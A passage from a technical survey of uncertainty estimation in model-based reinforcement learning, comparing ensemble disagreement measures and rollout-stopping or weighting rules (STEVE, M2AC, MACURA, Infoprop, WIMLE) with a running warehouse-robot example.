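| Where | Predictions | Standard deviation of the means | Largest pairwise difference | Root of total variance | Largest predicted standard deviation |
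|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| Unexplored ice | 0.4, 1.0, 1.3, 0.7, 1.6 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Frozen aisle | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The average prediction is 1.0 metres in every row, so an agent using only the average couldn't tell these places apart. The spread distinguishes the unexplored ice. In the frozen aisle, the robot's wheels spin and it moves only 0.2 metres. The members are all wrong by 0.8 metres, yet every measure is at or below its dry-floor value.

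A simple identity explains the asymmetry. If $y$ is the true outcome, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The left-hand side is the members' average squared error, and the last term is the squared spread. Since $(\bar\mu - y)^2$ can't be negative, the members' typical error is at least as large as their spread, so disagreement proves that some members are wrong. On the unexplored ice, their typical error is at least 0.42 metres, whatever the robot really does. MBPO, which builds its rollouts from individual members' predictions, would carry errors of this size into its training data. But agreement is only evidence that the members are right, because a small spread puts no limit on the error of their average.

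### Testing the measures where policies exploit the model

By 2021, offline methods were using several of these measures with little comparison between them. MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, used the largest predicted variance. MOReL, which ends a rollout with a penalty where the models differ too much, used the largest pairwise difference. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared these with the total ensemble variance and its square root, which they call the ensemble standard deviation. They also included two measures that use the members' full probability distributions. One is the variance, across members, of the log-likelihood of a sampled next state. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between one member and the rest.

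Lu and colleagues first trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on the other datasets for the same robot. This shows how well the uncertainty measures work on unfamiliar data, but not on data that a policy reaches by exploiting the model's errors. So they also trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They loaded every imagined state and action from these policies' rollouts into MuJoCo, which computed the true next state. They could then compare the uncertainty at each imagined step with the actual one-step error.

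The table gives Spearman rank correlations between uncertainty and error. A value of 1 means the uncertainty measure ranks the predictions perfectly from most to least accurate, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
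| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the best measure gets noticeably worse when the agent most needs it, but on Hopper it doesn't, so the loss isn't inevitable. The test may also slightly overstate how well the measures work. The policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty, so training rewarded them for finding places where the model was too optimistic, but not for finding places where the ensemble was also too confident. Training with the penalty would reward finding places with both errors.

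The largest predicted variance does nearly as well as the others, even though it is meant to capture noise and MuJoCo's physics has none. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Position*. When a network learns a mean and a variance together, the variance grows to account for the network's misfit. The learned variance is therefore the real noise plus the squared systematic error, which leaves only the squared error in a noiseless simulator.

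Whether a model's predicted variance reveals its uncertainty depends on the training loss. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released world model for a four-legged robot whose code computes the loss as the squared error of a sample drawn from the predicted distribution. For a predicted mean $\mu$, predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and true value $y$, the expected loss is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is always lowest at $\sigma = 0$. As a result, the predicted standard deviations had collapsed to less than a thousandth of the actual one-step error. An agent that measured uncertainty by the model's largest predicted variance would have seen almost none anywhere.

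Lu and colleagues also tested how well the measures detect the largest errors. For the largest 10% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an area under the curve of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the largest 1%, the area was 0.93, but the average precision was only 0.25. Very roughly, this means three in four alarms would be false, because such large errors are rare.

### Low uncertainty far from the data

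Lu and colleagues found that disagreement between models, often described as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, was better at detecting inaccurate predictions. They measured unfamiliarity as the distance from each imagined state and action to the nearest recorded one. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at picking out the least accurate tenth of predictions and 0.79 at picking out the most distant tenth, and it could be low far from any data.

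They take this to mean that the models had generalised. A robot that has driven only along the aisles might still have learned physics that holds in the open space between them, and its confidence there would be justified. This would be an advantage over methods that forbid unfamiliar actions. But networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, which Lu and colleagues mention as a known problem. The models would then agree far from the data without good reason. On these tasks, disagreement matched error more closely than it matched distance from the data. This favours the first explanation, but it can't show which explanation applies to any particular confident prediction.

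Also surprisingly, one-step error in the exploitative rollouts came in spikes rather than climbing steadily. After a spike, the rollout could return to states where the model's predictions were accurate again. Those later steps are useless as a forecast of the original trajectory. But a Dyna-style update uses each transition separately, so an accurate step from a state the real robot would not have reached can still be useful for training the value function.

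This suggested that an agent could use longer rollouts if it penalised the spikes heavily enough. Lu and colleagues fixed the rollout length at 20, compared with at most 5 in MOPO, and used the ensemble standard deviation with one automatic rule for setting the penalty. The average normalized score across twelve D4RL datasets rose from 34.2 to 49.0.

Lu and colleagues then searched for the best rollout length, penalty, measure and number of models on each dataset separately, which raised the average to 65.2. Nine of the twelve winning configurations used rollouts of 12 steps or more, including two on Hopper datasets that used more than 40 steps with penalty weights close to 40. The other three used 5 or 6 steps. The search changed several settings at once, so not all of the gain comes from longer rollouts. Scoring so many candidate policies is also a problem for an agent that can't try them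 out, and they left that to future work.

### When every member makes the same mistake

The frozen aisle is a case of shared bias. *DEUP* (2021), a paper proposing a different kind of uncertainty estimate, points out that if all the networks fail in a systematic way, the variance between them misses it and the learner can be confidently wrong. For squared error, the standard decomposition is

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

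Disagreement estimates only the variance. An ensemble can share a bias for several reasons, and some are easier to fix than others.

Models that share an architecture can agree on a wrong prediction. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the other. The training favoured smooth functions, as it usually does, so none of the networks followed the oscillations. They made similar errors there, so their disagreement stayed low, but the noise they predicted increased. An agent using this ensemble would mistake its model's errors in that region for randomness in the environment.

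In the robot model that Singh tested, each member even shared 89% of its parameters with all the others, and only five small output networks differed. When Singh trained five complete models separately, the spread over 100-step rollouts came about twice as close to the actual error but was still too small. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so independence may not account for the whole improvement.

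Sharing training data has a similar effect. Resampling the data can't add a skid that was never recorded. If the robot's speedometer read 5% too high on every trip, every ensemble member would learn the same 5% error, and a larger ensemble would reproduce it more consistently.

Missing variables are the hardest case. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a simulated task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block across a surface. They trained three members of a world model that predicts features of the next camera image, then changed the environment partway through each run and compared the result with an identical run without the change:

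| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | not affected by the physics | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the model became much less accurate, but its members' predictions agreed more closely. The lighting increased disagreement the most, although it did not affect how the block moved.

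The members received three successive frames, so in principle they could have detected the change in the floor from the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak tested whether the members used that motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion. One-step error changed by only a few percent, even on the slippery floor, where the block was sliding and its motion was the information the model lacked. Swapping in frames from a different scene had a much larger effect. The model therefore used the content of the earlier frames but not the movement between them.

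This happened because friction was the same throughout the training data and the block moved only while the arm was touching it. The current frame and the action were therefore nearly enough to predict what came next, and the members didn't need to learn about friction. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because different starting weights change how a network extrapolates from the inputs it uses but can't produce disagreement about a variable that every member ignores. They didn't train such an ensemble, but the argument is hard to fault when every member does ignore the variable.

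The gap between the predicted frame and the actual frame, however, doubled on the slippery floor. The robot in the frozen aisle could detect the ice in the same way after its first short slide, but a policy trained entirely on imagined trips has no real frames to compare with the predictions.

### From one step to many

In their replay, Lu and colleagues measured the error of each step from the state the rollout had reached. An agent choosing a plan also needs to know how far the whole rollout has drifted, and the evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between models reveals this.

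Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between model disagreement and prediction error over 100-step rollouts. Both tend to grow with every step, so a step counter would also score well, but disagreement ranked the errors better. The test used ten episodes from one robot with one gait, and nobody recorded whether the released model had trained on those episodes.

Khan and Šiljak removed the effect of the step count by comparing only predictions made at the same depth. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 at the first imagined step and fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth. When they pooled all the steps, counting steps predicted error as well as the ensemble did. The correlation also depends on the behaviour that produced the data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 for five models on data similar to the task policy's, and 0.027,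 which is indistinguishable from zero, on data from random behaviour.

Disagreement can even shrink as a rollout goes wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that in a common type of image-based model, rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones. Disagreement soon fell to its normal level, while the imagined body positions moved further from the true ones. The warehouse robot has the same problem on the far side of the ice, where each local prediction is fine but the robot is in the wrong place.

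The size of the disagreement is less reliable than the ranking. In Singh's test, the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the actual error after a single step, and the gap widened as the rollouts got longer. This was partly because the released code averaged the five members' predictions at every step and used that average as every member's next input, which erased the differences that had built up. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, the gap shrank by about three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

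An ensemble can also overstate its error. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) found that an ensemble's total variance on Hopper was too large for its one-step error. They suggest that each member's predicted variance already covered its own mistakes, so adding the spread between members counted the same error twice. A disagreement of 0.1 metres can therefore correspond to different errors in different ensembles, and any threshold or penalty based on disagreement needs to be fitted to the particular ensemble.

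### The number of members, and the alternatives to an ensemble

Adding models to an ensemble gives a steadier estimate of the spread in their predictions, but it also changes some measures of disagreement. If predictions scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 2.3 for five models and 3.1 for ten. A penalty tuned on the largest pairwise difference therefore becomes too strong if the ensemble grows. Lu and colleagues found that measures that take a maximum shifted as they added models, while the ensemble standard deviation hardly changed. The choice of measure matters less for ranking predictions, and Khan and Šiljak found that the largest pairwise difference and the spread put rollouts in almost the same order.

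There is no agreed best number of models for an ensemble. Lu and colleagues found that adding models strengthened the correlation between disagreement and error in some settings and weakened it in others, and the sizes selected in their search ranged from 6 to 13. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ensembles of 5, 7 and 10 models and reports no appreciable gain beyond 10. If the error comes from a bias that all the models share, disagreement won't reveal it, however many models are used.

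Training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one, so uncertainty estimators that need less compute are attractive. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction. The spread of repeated predictions is the uncertainty estimate. Flipout randomly changes the weights instead.

Tešnar, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources*, compared dropout and Flipout with a ten-member ensemble on data from a real underwater vehicle. The model could store only 100 data points at a time, and its uncertainty was used to decide which new points to keep. With the ensemble, keeping the uncertain points gave a cumulative test error of 21.5, against 28.6 for keeping points at random. With dropout, the best uncertainty-based rule gave 42.8, against 40.6 for random selection. Flipout did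 far worse than either. By these figures, dropout's uncertainty did not help in choosing data, although Tešnar and colleagues conclude that dropout works decently. The test is indirect because it measures how useful the uncertainty was, not how well it tracked error.

Ensembles don't always perform best in studies of other physical models. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), the best uncertainty estimates came from an exact Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases its uncertainty on the distance to the training points and needs a lot of computation on large datasets. Ensembles came second, ahead of dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a ten-member ensemble predicted the deformation of a car bumper more accurately than a version of dropout with learned rates, but the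 dropout version's error bands contained the true result in all five held-out simulations. Five simulations are too few to establish much about reliability, and any error bands will contain the true result if they are wide enough.

Benechehab and colleagues measured uncertainty by the standard deviation that a single network predicts, instead of by disagreement between models. The network predicts the parts of the next state one after another, each conditioned on the parts before it. Policies trained with this model on Hopper's medium data reached a normalized score of 67, against 14 with an ensemble. On medium-replay data the scores were 71 and 29, and on random data they were about equal. These scores are averages over three training runs on one robot, and some of the differences between runs were large.

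Surprisingly, the single network was often less accurate than the ensemble over longer rollouts. On the random data, its predictions ten steps ahead explained half the variance in the true states, while the ensemble's explained 94%. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that only one-step errors matter for an agent that learns from one transition at a time. If so, a good one-step uncertainty estimate is more useful to a Dyna-style agent than an accurate long forecast. This wouldn't be true for an agent that chooses between plans by their predicted outcomes.

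Another option is to measure how far an imagined state and action are from the recorded data. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the distance to the nearest recorded states and actions. Distance between raw states is a poor guide, since a centimetre near a shelf can matter more than a metre in the open, so they derived the distance from the learned model. They reported better policies than with ensemble penalties on several control and driving tasks. A method like this can flag unfamiliar inputs even when the members of an ensemble agree on them. It would still miss the ice in the frozen aisle, because the recorded trips there are close to the imagined one.

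## Can an agent decide separately where each rollout should end?

Suppose the warehouse robot starts 1,000 rollouts from states in its records. Of these, 900 start in a dry aisle, where the model stays accurate for 40 steps, and the other 100 start next to the ice, where it stays accurate for two. With a fixed length of two steps, the agent collects 2,000 accurate transitions out of a possible 36,200. With a fixed length of ten, it collects 9,200 accurate transitions and 800 unreliable ones, all of which concern the same tempting shortcut. Ending each rollout where its predictions fail would give the agent all 36,200 accurate transitions and no unreliable ones.

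A schedule that lengthens every rollout as training goes on, like MBPO's, has the same problem, because a model doesn't improve at the same rate everywhere. To choose where each rollout should end, the agent needs a signal it can compute during the rollout. Most methods use ensemble disagreement, so they would miss the mistake that all the networks share in the frozen aisle.

### From blending lengths to filtering steps

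*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced STEVE, an early method that uses rollouts to improve the targets for value updates. A rollout of $H$ steps contains $H+1$ possible targets, one for each point at which the agent could cut it short. Earlier work used one length for every state and tuned it by hand, to 10 on HalfCheetah but only 3 on Walker2d. STEVE computes all the targets and blends them instead of choosing one length.

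The agent trains four world models, four reward functions and four value functions. Each world model produces its own rollout, and combining these with every reward and value function gives 64 estimates of each target. If the estimates for length $i$ have mean $T_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the blended target is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i T_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the robot's target has a mean of 50 and a variance of 16 with no imagined steps, a mean of 54 and a variance of 4 with one step, and a mean of 70 and a variance of 64 with two. The weights are then 19%, 76% and 5%, and the blended target is 54. The two-step target, which might be high because of the ice, has little effect on the blend.

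This rule gives longer rollouts more weight when the value functions disagree about the current state and less when the models disagree. On Humanoid, the most complex task, almost all the weight soon went to the target with no imagined steps. With equal weights, or weights that decayed with rollout length, the agent learned quickly there at first but then fell behind one that learned without a model. A complete formula would also include each target's bias, but Buckman and colleagues left it out because they found no reliable way to estimate it. As a result, estimates that agree get the most weight even when they are wrong.

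*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) uses uncertainty to filter individual transitions instead. Its Dyna-style method, masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), runs a large batch of rollouts in parallel. At each imagined step, it ranks the new transitions by uncertainty and keeps only the most certain ones for training. The fraction it keeps falls with depth, from 45% at the first step to 5% at the last when the maximum rollout length is ten.

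Ranking suits ensembles because their disagreement is better at ordering predictions by error than at estimating the size of each error. But the agent keeps the same fraction however good the model is. It would keep 45% of the first steps whether every rollout in the batch were on ice or on dry floor.

With single-step rollouts, M2AC and MBPO did about equally well. As the maximum length rose to ten, MBPO's returns dropped quickly, while M2AC's held up or improved on most tasks. On versions of Walker2d with random noise added to the actions, M2AC also did worse with longer rollouts.

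*Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and Lv, 2021) set the rollout length directly from the uncertainty. In its simulated driving tasks, the agent subtracted a multiple of the ensemble variance from a base length.

### MACURA: continuing while the model is accurate enough

MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replaces the ranking with a threshold $\kappa$ on the ensemble's uncertainty. The agent ends each rollout at the first step where the uncertainty reaches $\kappa$ and discards that step.

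MACURA measures uncertainty with the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two normal distributions are, averaged over all pairs of networks. For two networks that predict a single number with means $\mu_e$ and $\mu_f$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it reduces to

$$D = \frac{(\mu_e - \mu_f)^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

For the five-member ensemble that predicted how far the robot would move, the average is 0.6 on dry floor, 562 on the unexplored ice and 0 in the frozen aisle. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ makes disagreement count for less where the networks predict more noise. If the networks had predicted a scatter of 10 centimetres instead of 1, the average on the unexplored ice would be 5.6.

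The threshold adjusts itself. Every rollout starts from a recorded state, so the uncertainty of its first step shows what the measure looks like close to the data. In each round of rollouts, the agent finds the 95th percentile of these first-step scores. It then averages the percentiles from all rounds so far and multiplies the result by a scaling factor $\xi$, which is the one setting that needs tuning for each task:

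$$\kappa = \xi \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat u_k$$

Here $\hat u_k$ is the percentile from round $k$. Setting the threshold from these percentiles partly solves the problem that the same disagreement can mean different errors in different ensembles, because an ensemble with unusually small disagreement also gets a small threshold. But "accurate enough" is then a relative standard, so with $\xi = 1$, roughly 95% of first steps pass even if the model is poor everywhere. On the humanoid task, $\kappa$ began high and fell during training. Fixed thresholds of 300 and 150 both made learning unstable, at different stages.

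MACURA still caps every rollout at ten steps, because $\kappa$ limits only the error of each step. The theorem behind the method counts one unit of error for the first step, two for the second and so on, since later states inherit the earlier errors. Before discounting, that adds up to 55 units for ten steps and 5,050 for 100. The theorem also requires both the real and imagined trajectories to stay in the accurate region. The agent can't observe the real trajectory, so MACURA assumes that the two stay close together. If a real robot drifted a centimetre per step from the imagined one, it would pass the test at every step, but after 40 steps it could be against the shelving while the imagined robot was still in the middle of the aisle.

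On MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned much faster than MBPO and M2AC, especially on Ant and Humanoid, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. Some of this advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its real actions and MBPO and M2AC did not. Without that noise, MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid. But the stopping rule also helped. In tests that changed only that rule, replacing its threshold with M2AC's ranking substantially lowered performance, and replacing its uncertainty measure with M2AC's, a KL divergence between one network and the rest, made training diverge. That fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that a KL measure of this kind barely tracked error on HalfCheetah.

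### Infoprop: separating noise from model error

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed Infoprop to make much longer rollouts usable. It changes both how a rollout gets from one state to the next and how the agent decides when to end it.

Each draw in an ordinary rollout contains real noise, which belongs there, and the error of the randomly chosen network, which doesn't. Infoprop treats the draw as a message received over a noisy line and tries to recover what was sent. For a single number, each step works like this:

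1. Combine the networks into one estimate of the environment, with mean $\bar\mu$ and noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$. Networks that predict less noise count for more in the mean.
2. Calculate the variance of the networks' means around $\bar\mu$. This is $\sigma_\Delta^2$, the model-error variance.
3. Draw a next state $\hat s$ in the usual way.
4. Correct it, using the standard formula of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements.

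The correction is

$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad \tilde s \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu),\; (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2\big)$$

and the rollout continues from the corrected state $\tilde s$. If the networks agree perfectly, $K$ is 1 and the agent uses the draw unchanged. The more they disagree, the closer $K$ gets to 0 and the less the draw matters.

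On dry floor, the robot's networks predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, and the means they predict differ with a standard deviation of 0.014. That makes $K$ one third. If the draw is 1.03 metres, the corrected state comes from a distribution centred on 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Over many draws, the corrected states scatter by 0.01 metres, which matches the estimated real noise, while the uncorrected draws scatter by 0.017. If the steps are independent, after 40 of them the uncorrected rollouts have spread by 11 centimetres and the corrected ones by 6, which is how far real robots would spread.

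The correction removes the scatter but not the error in the average prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that this error is negligible wherever they use the model. On the unexplored ice the error is not negligible, but in the corrected rollout the robot still moves 1 metre, give or take a centimetre, and the prediction looks as reliable as it does on dry floor. Infoprop therefore depends on its stopping tests more than the usual method does, because the spread of its rollouts no longer shows when the model is wrong.

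### Two stopping tests

Both tests ask how much remains unknown about the real next state once the agent has seen the model's draw. This is the information lost in the step, and it depends on the variance left after the correction:

$$\mathbb{H} = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,(1-K)\bar\sigma^2\big) - \log_2 \Delta z$$

The result is in bits, and $\Delta z$ is the size of the grid used to measure the state. A finer grid gives more bits for the same uncertainty, so results are comparable only on the same grid. With a grid of 3.26 centimetres, which gives round numbers, the robot loses 0.05 bits per step on dry floor and 0.34 on the unexplored ice.

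The first test ends the rollout if a single step loses more than $\lambda_1$, and the second ends it if the total loss so far exceeds $\lambda_2$. After each retraining, the agent computes the loss for every transition in its real data. It sets $\lambda_1$ at the 99th percentile of these losses and $\lambda_2$ at 100 times the first percentile, which allows for 100 steps at the model's best quality. Other methods, such as the offline method NEUBAY, also take a threshold from a quantile. In tasks with many state variables, each variable has its own pair of thresholds, and the rollout ends when any variable exceeds either of its thresholds.

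Say the first percentile is 0.02 bits and the 99th is 0.1. The single-step limit is then 0.1 bits and the budget is 2 bits. A rollout along ordinary dry floor loses 0.05 bits at every step, half the single-step limit, so that limit alone would never end it. After 40 steps it has used the whole budget, and the next step ends it. The table compares this with other rollouts. On the icy shortcut, the robot drives five steps on dry floor, four on ice and then continues on dry floor.

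| Rollout | Bits lost per step | With only the single-step test | With only the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known aisle | 0.02 | never stops | stops after 100 steps |
| Ordinary dry floor | 0.05 | never stops | stops after 40 steps |
| Edge of the recorded area | 0.09 | never stops | stops after 22 steps |
| Icy shortcut | 0.05, but 0.34 on ice | stops at the first step on ice | stops after 16 steps |

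The last row shows why a budget can't replace the single-step test. With only the budget, the imagined robot would cross the ice and drive seven more steps before its 2 bits ran out.

The formula also caps the loss. However widely the networks disagree, the remaining variance can't exceed the noise they predict, so the loss in this example can't exceed 0.34 bits, and a limit of 0.4 would never stop a rollout. The disagreement is 30 times as large on ice as on dry floor, but the loss is only 0.29 bits higher. The limit therefore has to be close to the normal range to work, which is a good reason to take it from the model's own scores on real data.

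### Better data, but less stable learning

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared the rollouts directly by training an agent on Hopper for 120,000 real steps and then starting rollouts from its stored states. MBPO's rollouts had spread widely within 11 steps. MACURA's were more consistent within their ten-step cap. Infoprop's ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MACURA's single-step test kept its rollouts realistic early on but not later. The plots compare the overall spread of the rollouts, one state variable at a time, so they don't show whether each rollout matches the real trajectory from the same start.

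Infoprop's longer rollouts didn't always bring more reward. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA and clearly beat MBPO across HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. Its rollouts were much longer than either method's on every task except Ant, where its rollouts got shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the Ant model had overfitted to its earliest data.

On the humanoid task, performance became unstable towards the end of training. The imagined data still matched the real data, and the rollouts got shorter when the policy changed suddenly, as they should. But the value function's training error peaked when performance dropped, and more updates per real step made the instability start earlier. The instability probably arose because the value function overfitted and then lost some of its ability to learn from new data.

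A test on Hopper by Frauenknecht and colleagues supports this. They varied the percentile for the single-step limit, where a lower percentile means stricter filtering. The 97th percentile gave the most accurate data but unstable learning, while the 99.99th gave more stable learning than the usual 99th. When they added layer normalisation, a standard way to keep the signals inside a network at a steady scale, learning was stable even at the 97th. In earlier work, a very small $\xi$ also destabilised MACURA's training on Humanoid. A strict rule leaves the agent with a narrow set of transitions, and the value function can overfit to them even if they are accurate.

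### Stopping a rollout or giving doubtful steps less weight

A less drastic option is to keep every step but let the doubtful ones count for less. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, multiply each imagined transition's contribution to the value update by

$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma + 1}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions from seven models, averaged over the state variables and the reward. A transition with $\sigma = 0$ counts fully, one with $\sigma = 1$ counts half, and one with $\sigma = 3$ counts a quarter. Real transitions always have a weight of 1. Each model also takes a random input, so that it can produce several distinct outcomes for the same action, such as a foot that either grips or slips, instead of their average. As a result, $\sigma$ includes real randomness as well as disagreement between models.

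Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights don't change the values the agent would eventually learn from a given set of transitions. They present this as an advantage, since the weighting reduces noise without adding bias, but it also means the weighting can't remove existing bias. Suppose a real transition implies that a state is worth 20 and an imagined one implies 60. With equal weights the agent settles on 40, and with a weight of 0.25 on the imagined transition it settles on 28. Without a real transition, it settles on 60 whatever the weight. The robot has never driven on the ice, so with a low weight it would become overoptimistic about the shortcut more slowly, and the optimism would spread less to other states, but the weight wouldn't correct it.

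A second proof supports weights proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, in a simplified setting where the errors average to zero. WIMLE's weights fall much more slowly as $\sigma$ grows. Going from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 3$ cuts WIMLE's weight in half, while a weight proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ would fall to a ninth.

The experimental results are still strong. On a humanoid running task, WIMLE without the weighting learned more slowly, and early on it could do worse than the same agent without a model. With the weighting, results improved as rollouts went from one imagined step to four and then six, and eight steps did no serious harm. On a hurdling task, learning remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps. WIMLE solved 8 of the 14 tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, while two strong model-free methods solved 4 and 5. Some of the improvement comes from the new type of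 model, because a conventional one with the same weighting did significantly worse on the running task.

Aghabozorgi and colleagues also report that Infoprop isn't competitive on the running task. But Infoprop and WIMLE differ in their models and value functions, so this is weak evidence about whether stopping or weighting works better. Aghabozorgi and colleagues still chose WIMLE's rollout length for each task, from 1 to 8 steps, and they leave adapting it to future work.

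Pan and colleagues made a more direct comparison within M2AC, between ending each rollout at its first doubtful step and always running it to the maximum length but discarding the doubtful transitions. In tests on one noisy version of HalfCheetah, the second mode ran more slowly but gave better results, which they attribute to much more varied imagined data. Their theory doesn't explain this result, because it describes a rollout that permanently stops using the model at the first doubtful step.

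### Judging each step or the whole path

A Dyna-style agent can reasonably continue a rollout past a doubtful step, because it can still learn from accurate transitions that come later. This favours judging each step on its own.

Even when each step of a rollout is accurate, small errors can accumulate and make the data misleading. An imagined robot might drift into a state that no real robot could occupy, such as halfway through a shelf. Even if every state is possible, the agent may train on situations that its policy would rarely encounter. A limit on the whole path guards against both problems.

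A planner depends on the path even more, because one bad early step makes a rollout's total reward unreliable. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) had agents already trained with MBPO plan with the learned model at every step, to help them cope with physics that had changed since training. Each planning rollout ended when the largest pairwise difference passed a threshold. In a test with a simulated robot arm, this made the agent more robust, but without the threshold, planning did worse than the original policy alone. Testing each step on its own was enough to prevent that, although it couldn't have detected slow drift.

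Infoprop's running total responds to slow drift, but it only adds up the losses and ignores how the dynamics can stretch or shrink an early error, by the factor $L$ in the error bounds. A small error when a one-legged hopper is about to tip over adds no more to the total than the same error in a stable position. STEVE captures this effect because each of its models continues from its own predictions, so the dynamics act on the differences between them. This requires a separate rollout for every model, and in Singh's test on the four-legged robot, even separate rollouts understated the error.

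### Stopping rollouts while the world model is still learning

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses a stopping rule to train the world model itself, whereas the stopping rules and weightings in the methods above affect a policy's data or the scores of plans. The model predicts up to 32 steps in a row from its own outputs and is trained on the errors at all of those steps, so it learns to handle errors in its own predictions. Early in training, however, the later predictions are so poor that they can harm the training signal, and they take just as long to compute.

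Zymla and colleagues use the disagreement between five prediction heads to decide where rollouts end, but they apply the rule to a whole batch at once, not to each rollout separately. Training begins with a warm-up of 50 rounds of single-step prediction and 10 rounds at full length. After that, the rollouts end at the first step where the average disagreement reaches a fixed threshold, but never before step 4. To set the threshold, they recorded the disagreement at a chosen depth over the last ten rounds of warm-up, took the median and averaged it over at least three runs. Depth 2 gave a threshold of 0.081 and depth 8 gave 0.133.

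They trained on about six million recorded steps from a simulated four-legged robot. The strictest threshold, from depth 2, worked best:

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed to match the fixed 32-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Fixed at 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

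The adaptive rule reduced computation by 72%, but a fixed length of 8 reduced it by 66% and gave the lowest error over 32 steps. The adaptive rule had the advantage in forecasts of 160 steps, which is far longer than the models trained on. Policies trained inside the adaptive model did no better or worse than those trained inside the fixed 32-step model.

Dropout was a poor substitute for the ensemble. With 10% or 40% of the units switched off, rollouts mostly stayed at the four-step minimum, so the rule had almost no effect. At 80%, rollouts lengthened during training, but the model's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's.

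Zymla and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimate was needed. They recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run, then trained a new model with the same sequence of lengths and no uncertainty check. The new model was as accurate as the adaptive one at every forecast length, to within the variation between runs. The gain therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them at a suitable pace. The uncertainty estimate removed the need to tune that pace by hand.

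## How does pessimism protect an agent that cannot collect new data?

If the stopping rule in MACURA or Infoprop misses a false success, the agent can still discover the error by trying it in the real environment. An offline agent can't, so the false success can go on influencing its policy until deployment.

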